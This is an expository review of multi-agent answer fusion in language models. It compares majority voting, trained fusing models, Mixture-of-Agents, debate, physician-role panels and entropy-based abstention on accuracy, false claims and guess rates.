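A fusing agent would be much more accurate if it could recognise when the minority is right. In debates on 1,754 questions, *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found 686 two-to-one splits, and the lone agent was right in 175 of them. Overturning the majority in only those 175 cases would raise overall accuracy by ten percentage points. Always following the lone agent would give a wrong answer in the other 511 splits, so the study uses a trained classifier to decide when to overturn the vote.

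A fusing model can also weigh minority answers without special training. Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, ran Gemini 3 Flash as four agents that solved problems by debate, planning, wide search and direct reasoning. For questions with short answers, a fifth agent compared the reasoning behind the results instead of counting votes. On a set of visual puzzles, the wide search solved 14% of the tasks that the other three methods all missed, despite its lower average accuracy. A vote could easily discard such lone answers. Kankariya and Arık also found that removing some of the four agents could improve accuracy with up to 85% fewer tokens, which they attribute to less interference during synthesis.

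A fusing model can be trained directly to keep the right answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read eight solutions to a maths problem and write a final one. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its final answer was correct. The model could pick one of the eight answers or combine correct steps from several. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four maths competitions.

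| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote of eight | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Untrained fusing model | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Trained fusing model | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of eight correct | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

Without training, the fusing model was on average no better than a vote, but after training it beat the vote on every competition, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. The advantage was largest when even the most common answer had few votes. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on problems where the majority was wrong, its accuracy on AIME 2025 was just 46.1%. A model also needs examples of correct majorities to learn when to follow them.

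*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems from scratch, not for combining several attempts. To address this, the paper adds training examples that include candidate solutions.

Another approach directs the fusing model to the points where agents disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, not the Jiangnan group that developed XAgents) describes AgentAuditor, a system that arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree that branches wherever two agents take different steps. At each split, it compares the evidence and follows the branch with stronger evidence. The researchers trained its judge on examples in which the number of agents supporting a branch was not a reliable sign that the branch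 was correct.

AgentAuditor beat a majority vote by about 3.2 points on average across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. An ordinary language-model judge did about as well as the vote. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer 65% of the time. The agents were all small models, so a stronger judge might need less training.

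Its gains were smallest on MMLU, the benchmark that relies most on knowledge, at 1.0 to 2.1 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.7 on the three maths benchmarks. This difference makes sense because a fusing agent can find a mistake in a calculation by redoing the step. If one specialist gives an opening date of 1869 and two give 1859, there may be no reasoning to check, and the fusing agent has to rely on its own memory. When it runs on the same base model as the specialists, that memory may contain the same misconception. A specialist that quotes a document with the opening date would give the fusing agent evidence it could check.

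## Whether fused answers contain fewer hallucinations at equal cost

Researchers can also test the designers' conclusion directly by comparing whole systems with single models. Most of the evidence comes from systems without domain rules. Combining several answers often improves accuracy, but a plain vote or repeated sampling from one good model usually works as well as a more elaborate system. It is harder to tell whether fusion reduces hallucination, because few of the tests count false claims.

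### Accuracy, false claims and guessing

At least three measures could show an improvement:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly.
- **False claims per answer** is the number of false statements divided by the number of answers given. In long answers, it includes false details around a correct main point.
- **The guess rate** is how often the system gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly.

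Fusion can improve one of these and worsen another. The table compares one specialist with two panels of three on 100 hypothetical questions, assuming one claim per answer. Every specialist answers the same 60 questions correctly. On each of the other 40, a specialist declines half the time and otherwise guesses, and a fifth of its guesses are right. The specialists guess independently and never make the same wrong guess.

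| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | False claims per answer | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 64 | 16 | 20 | 64% | 0.20 | 44% |
| Panel that answers if any specialist does | 67 | 28 | 5 | 67% | 0.29 | 85% |
| Panel that answers only if two specialists agree | 61 | 0 | 39 | 61% | 0 | 0% |

The first panel picks one of the available answers at random. It rarely declines, because at least one of the three specialists guesses on 35 of the 40 hard questions. This makes it the most accurate of the three systems, so it would rank highest on a test that reports only accuracy, but it also gives the most false answers. The second panel receives the same answers from its specialists and gives no false answers, but it also loses a few correct guesses.

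### Several models or one model sampled repeatedly

Mixture-of-Agents was an early and influential system for fusing complete answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged six open-weight models in three layers:

1. Each model answers the question independently.
2. Each model reads all six answers and writes a new one.
3. One model reads the six new answers and writes the final answer.

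This takes 13 calls. The fusing prompt warns that some answers may be biased or incorrect, but there are no votes or relevance grades.

Wang and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Agents on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares answers to 805 instructions with answers from an earlier GPT-4 model. It had a length-adjusted win rate of 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. This was impressive for a group of open-weight models, but win rate is not one of the three measures above, and a judge can prefer a well-written answer that contains a false claim.

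Wang and colleagues also tested whether using different models helps by comparing six answers from six models with six answers from one model, using two layers. The six models scored 61.3% and the single model scored 56.7%, but the single-model result depends on which model is used. The 56.7% matches the score they report elsewhere for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the source of the answers. In that same comparison, WizardLM 8x22B scored 63.8%, higher than the six-model mixture.

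Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method, Self-MoA, in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Self-MoA takes several answers from the best single model and has a fusing model merge them. With six WizardLM answers, it scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for six answers from six models. Both versions used the same fusing model and seven calls, so they cost about the same.

Li and colleagues then tried models with real specialisms: a general model, a code model and a maths model, each with about 7 billion parameters or a similar computing cost. They tested 13 mixtures of six answers, each fused by the general model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

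| Answers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Code (CRUX) | Maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best specialist | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Two from each specialist, merged | 67.9 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| The best mixture for each test, merged | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six from the best specialist, merged | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

Self-MoA beat every mixture on all three tests. On code and maths, even the best mixture scored lower than a single answer from the right specialist, so fusion lost correct answers that the system already had. The fusing agent caused part of the loss in maths. It lowered the score even when all six answers came from the maths model, whereas using a maths model to fuse them raised the score slightly, to 69.8%.

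To explain these results, Li and colleagues fitted an equation to about 70 mixtures per test:

t = αq + βd + γ,

where t is the accuracy of the fused answers, q is the average accuracy of the models that supplied them, and d is how much the answers differ. They measured d with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers in a set. They also rescaled q and d, so α and β show how much accuracy changes when quality or diversity rises by one standard deviation.

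| Test | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

Both quality and diversity help, but quality matters more on every test. On CRUX, a mixture that loses one standard deviation of quality has to gain 3.2 standard deviations of diversity to make up for it. This is a problem for panels that include specialists from less relevant fields, if those specialists are weaker on the question.

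Conditions most favoured mixtures when Li and colleagues combined the three tests without labelling which test each question came from. Two of the 13 mixtures then scored higher than six answers from the code model, which had the highest average score. Their leads were only 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points, and the best of 13 attempts could easily lead by that much through luck. Using the right specialist for each test scored 62.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best mixture, so recognising the type of question improved the score more than mixing the specialists' answers.

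Some evidence also favours combining different models. Once 30 answers from one model had been merged, adding answers from a second model of similar ability raised MMLU accuracy by about two points, but adding answers from a model five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Self-MoA is the natural baseline for a panel of expert prompts on one base model, which only adds roles to it.

### Voting without discussion

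An even simpler baseline leaves out the fusing agent and counts votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much of the gain from debates between agents comes from voting alone, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In some debates, the agents read each other's answers and revised their own. In others, a central agent read all the answers and wrote the new one, much as a fusing agent does. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, using the best number of rounds for each type of debate.

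| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five answers and a vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate between agents, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent | 66.7 | 60.9 |

Voting beat every form of debate on average and needed fewer calls. The central agent did worse than a single answer, mostly because it did badly on arithmetic and school maths. With Qwen, the vote was right on 99% of the arithmetic problems and the central agent on 43% to 55%. These are small models, and a stronger fusing agent would make fewer such mistakes, but the result is a reason not to replace a vote with a model's judgement when a program can count the answers.

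Choi and colleagues explain why discussion adds so little with a simple model of belief. Imagine that an agent has ten points spread over the possible answers, six of them on the right one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then hears five answers from agents like itself and adds a point for each. On average three of the five are right, which gives it nine points out of 15, or 60% again. In symbols,

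E[pₜ | earlier beliefs] = pₜ₋₁,

where pₜ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round t. A process with this property is a martingale. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but the average stays the same. A vote, by contrast, amplifies the agents' existing advantage, as in the jury theorem.

The proof assumes that agents only count answers. An agent that recognised a good argument could do better, but in the experiments the agents' average accuracy hardly changed between rounds. Choi and colleagues also tried making agents keep an answer that matched the majority, or sometimes adopt the majority's answer. Both changes improved the debates, but on average neither beat the original vote.

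One part of the study very nearly tests expert prompts at equal cost. Choi and colleagues gave the five Qwen agents different roles, such as mathematician, lawyer and programmer for school maths, or doctor and psychologist for medicine. The accuracies below come from this test and the main experiment.

| Method | School maths, no roles | School maths, roles | Medicine, no roles | Medicine, roles |
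|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (average) | 87.1 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Five answers and a vote | 94.0 | 93.7 | 79.4 | 82.4 |
| Best debate | 90.3 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 84.2 |

In medicine, giving agents roles barely changed the accuracy of single answers but raised the accuracy of the vote by 2.9 points. This supports the design, since it is what one would expect if roles make errors overlap less. However, the medical test has 272 questions, so the gain is about eight questions and could be chance. In school maths, roles made individual agents less accurate and did not help the vote.

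### Physician roles on one base model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the most prominent recent system to use a panel of prompted roles. Several simulated physicians together ask questions about a patient's case and order tests before they settle on a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a study in *Science*, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

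The comparison with physicians shows that the system is good at diagnosis, but not that the panel is the reason. For that, the base model working alone is the better baseline. The 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), makes this comparison with OpenAI's o3:

| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost of medical care per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
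| MAI-DxO with o3, lower spending | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, higher spending | 85.5% | $7,184 |

At about the same medical spending, the panel was 6.9 percentage points more accurate than o3 alone. This gain is probably real, since the standard error of the difference across the benchmark's 304 cases is about three points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The cheaper version of the panel was about as accurate as o3 alone but cut medical costs by more than two thirds, which may be more valuable in practice.

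The costs are for medical care, mainly tests, not computation. A panel that deliberates before each decision uses more tokens than a single model, and the comparison with plain o3 doesn't show how well o3 would do with the same number of tokens. It also doesn't separate the effect of the roles from the effect of the procedure they follow. A single agent might gain as much from a checklist that included considering alternatives and weighing the price of each test.

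The size of the gain also depends on the base model. The average improvement across models from several providers was 11 points, more than o3 gained. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report on the *Science* study, also notes that the results depend heavily on the model and that the system's gains in emergency cases were limited.

### Equal answers and equal tokens

Two systems that produce the same number of answers can still use very different amounts of computation. A stricter comparison therefore counts tokens.

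Tran and Kiela gave single agents and multi-agent systems equal budgets of thinking tokens and found that the single agents did better on multi-hop reasoning, where a question takes several linked steps to answer. One plausible reason is that a single agent keeps all its earlier reasoning in view, whereas a team member sees only what the others pass on and cannot recover a detail they leave out.

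This result may not carry over to simple factual questions. A team answering those doesn't have to pass along a chain of reasoning, and comparing several short answers can reveal an error that would go unnoticed in one long answer. But voting over repeated samples has the same advantage and doesn't require specialists.

### A council in three versions

*When One Model Isn't Enough (and You Know It)*, a newsletter post by guillermopower, reports that a council of three models had a hallucination rate of 7.0% on the HaluEval benchmark, compared with 12.0% for the best single model. The post attributes these widely quoted figures to the council study by Wu and colleagues, which has changed a great deal between versions.

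| Version | Members | Fusing model | Council's rate on HaluEval | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Seed 2.0 Pro | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| As the post describes it | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.2 | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

The 7.0% figure appears in neither the April nor the September version, so it probably comes from one in between. It is not safe to rely on, because the current version no longer includes the HaluEval test.

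The April figures also have problems. *Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the council gave truthful answers to 82.6% of TruthfulQA questions and "both truthful and informative" answers to 91.3%. This is impossible, since every answer in the second group also belongs in the first. The paper also reports 71.2% accuracy on problems with ten reasoning steps, the same figure that the newsletter post gives for a council with two newer members and a different fusing model.

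The April version also shows how misleading it is to assume that errors are independent. Wu and colleagues multiplied the three members' hallucination rates (18%, 16% and 19%) to estimate that all three would hallucinate on the same claim only 0.55% of the time. The council's measured hallucination rate on question answering was 10.1%, about 18 times as high. Part of the gap could come from errors the members share, and the rest could come from the fusing model sometimes accepting a false claim that only one or two members made.

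The post reports that 19% of the council's errors were hallucinations shared by all the members, while in 41% one member had the right answer and the council overruled it. If those figures are right, poor fusion caused more of the council's errors than shared hallucination did.

The September version is more careful and addresses a different question. Three models answer 100 research questions from the DRACO benchmark without looking anything up. An analyst then writes detailed notes on where the answers agree and conflict, and a writer composes the final answer from the notes alone. A judge scores each answer against about 39 criteria per question. Most criteria reward content that a good answer should include, and the rest penalise specific faults.

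The fused answers scored about the same as those of the council's best member, Claude Opus 5, but took far more output tokens to produce. The council generated an average of 70,413 per question and Claude alone 24,035, so Claude could have answered almost three times with the same number of tokens. Wu and colleagues did not test a council of three Claude answers, which would be the counterpart of Self-MoA.

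They did include two other baselines:

- **Selection in hindsight.** Choosing the best of the three members' answers for each question would have scored 72.35, or 1.36 points more than the council. Synthesis therefore didn't quite make up for the lack of a perfect selector, although the council beat the best member on 42 questions.
- **Fusion in one step.** When Grok 4.6 merged the same three answers directly, without an analyst, it scored 69.12, or 1.87 points less than the council (95% interval 0.33 to 3.48). But on the 68 questions where both methods ran on the same labelled version of Grok, direct fusion led by 1.69 points. The analyst's contribution is thus uncertain, though it tripled the tokens spent on fusion.

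Grok scored only 50.19 when it answered alone. A fusing agent can produce a much better answer than it could write by itself, as long as the members supply the material.

Measured against the criteria, the council kept 99.1% of the points that all three members had made, 85.7% of those that two had made and 51.1% of those that only one had made. Direct fusion kept even fewer of the points made by only one member, 43.7%. The judge was looking for these points, so dropping them was a loss.

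None of this measures false claims per answer. The criteria check for expected content and known faults, not whether each statement is true, and they can penalise caution. On a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, the council's analyst ruled out naming a best insurer without comparing the policies' wording, and the council repeatedly expressed doubt in its final answer that the budget would be enough. It scored lower than all three members on that question, partly because the judge wanted a ranking and a clearer verdict on the budget, although declining to guess may have made the answer more trustworthy.

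### Declining when models disagree

Disagreement between models can also be a reason not to answer. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) collects about 40 answers to each question from a team of models, groups them by meaning and returns the most common one. It also calculates the semantic entropy of all the answers together, and the system can decline to answer when the entropy is high.

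Suppose a team of three models gives 13 answers each. If one model always repeats a misconception and the other two are always right, the correct answer wins by 26 to 13. The entropy is

H = −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓) ≈ 0.64.

If the first model had given all 39 answers, the entropy would have been zero and nothing would have revealed the error. Using a team of models therefore exposes one model's misconception, provided the others don't share it.

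If two of the models share the misconception, the wrong answer wins by 26 to 13, but the entropy is still 0.64. A system that declines to answer when entropy exceeds 0.5 would avoid this hallucination. It would also withhold the correct answer in the first case, because entropy measures how much the models disagree, not which answer is correct. If all three share the misconception, the entropy is zero and the system presents the error as fact.

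Till and colleagues tested teams drawn from 15 open-weight models on 11 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. For comparison, they had each member alone generate as many answers as the whole team. The table shows the average relative improvement for 586 teams whose members were strong and similar in ability.

| Measure | Against the best member | Against the median member |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1.3% | +3.7% |
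| Telling right answers from wrong ones | +1.8% | +5.6% |
| Accuracy when declining uncertain questions | +2.8% | +5.4% |

The last measure is the average accuracy on the questions still answered as the system declines more and more of the uncertain ones. All 586 teams scored higher on it than their best member. The teams are all drawn from the same 15 models and overlap heavily, so this is weaker evidence than 586 separate experiments would be. It is still one of the better results for fusion, because the comparison is between equal numbers of answers, the baseline is demanding and the measure tracks something close to hallucination. Teams can also be cheaper than their best member, since some of their answers come from less expensive models.

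The benefit grew with the strength of the models, which is surprising because stronger models tend to share more errors. Till and colleagues suggest that strong models also repeat their own errors more consistently, which makes the errors harder to detect with one model and leaves more to find by adding a second. Weak models often disagreed with correct answers, which caused false alarms.

These teams consisted of different models without expert prompts. A panel built on one base model would probably gain much less, because its members share most of their errors. The teams can also still fail on niche topics, where only one member may answer correctly and the others can outvote it. To prevent this, Till and colleagues propose weighting the votes by known strengths or by confidence, as Uncertainty-Aware Fusion does.

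### Looking up evidence or choosing a cautious model

Fusion mostly recombines what is already in its members' answers. In the September council study, the judge listed 933 desirable points that none of the three members had made, and the council's answer covered only 2.3% of them. On six questions that depended on specific, hard-to-find facts, the council scored 44.2, below both GPT-5.6 Sol (46.5) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (47.1). Wu and colleagues explain that the members often left out the required facts, so the fusing agent had little relevant material to combine.

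Retrieval can fill such gaps and correct a misconception that every member shares. However, the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. Till and colleagues see retrieval as complementary to comparing answers, though they did not test the combination. A system could, for example, look up evidence only when its samples disagree, which would require fewer searches but miss shared errors.

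Choosing a model that guesses less may be the easiest option if the only aim is to reduce false answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guess rates with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The second column below gives the rates it reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The last two columns show how many false answers each rate would produce per 100 questions if the model answered 60% or 70% correctly. These accuracies are invented to show the effect of the guess rate alone.

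| Model | Guess rate | False answers at 60% accuracy | False answers at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 23.6 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

If fusion raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, a large gain by the standards of these studies, a model with a guess rate of 59% would give about six fewer false answers per 100 questions. Switching to a model with 60% accuracy and a guess rate of 4% would give 22 fewer, without any extra calls. To match that through accuracy alone, the first model would have to answer more than 97% of questions correctly.

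Real models also differ in accuracy, and a low guess rate is not enough by itself. A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero and be useless. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. If one false answer does as much harm as three correct answers do good, a model with 60 right and 20 wrong breaks even, while one with 50 right and 2 wrong is clearly better.
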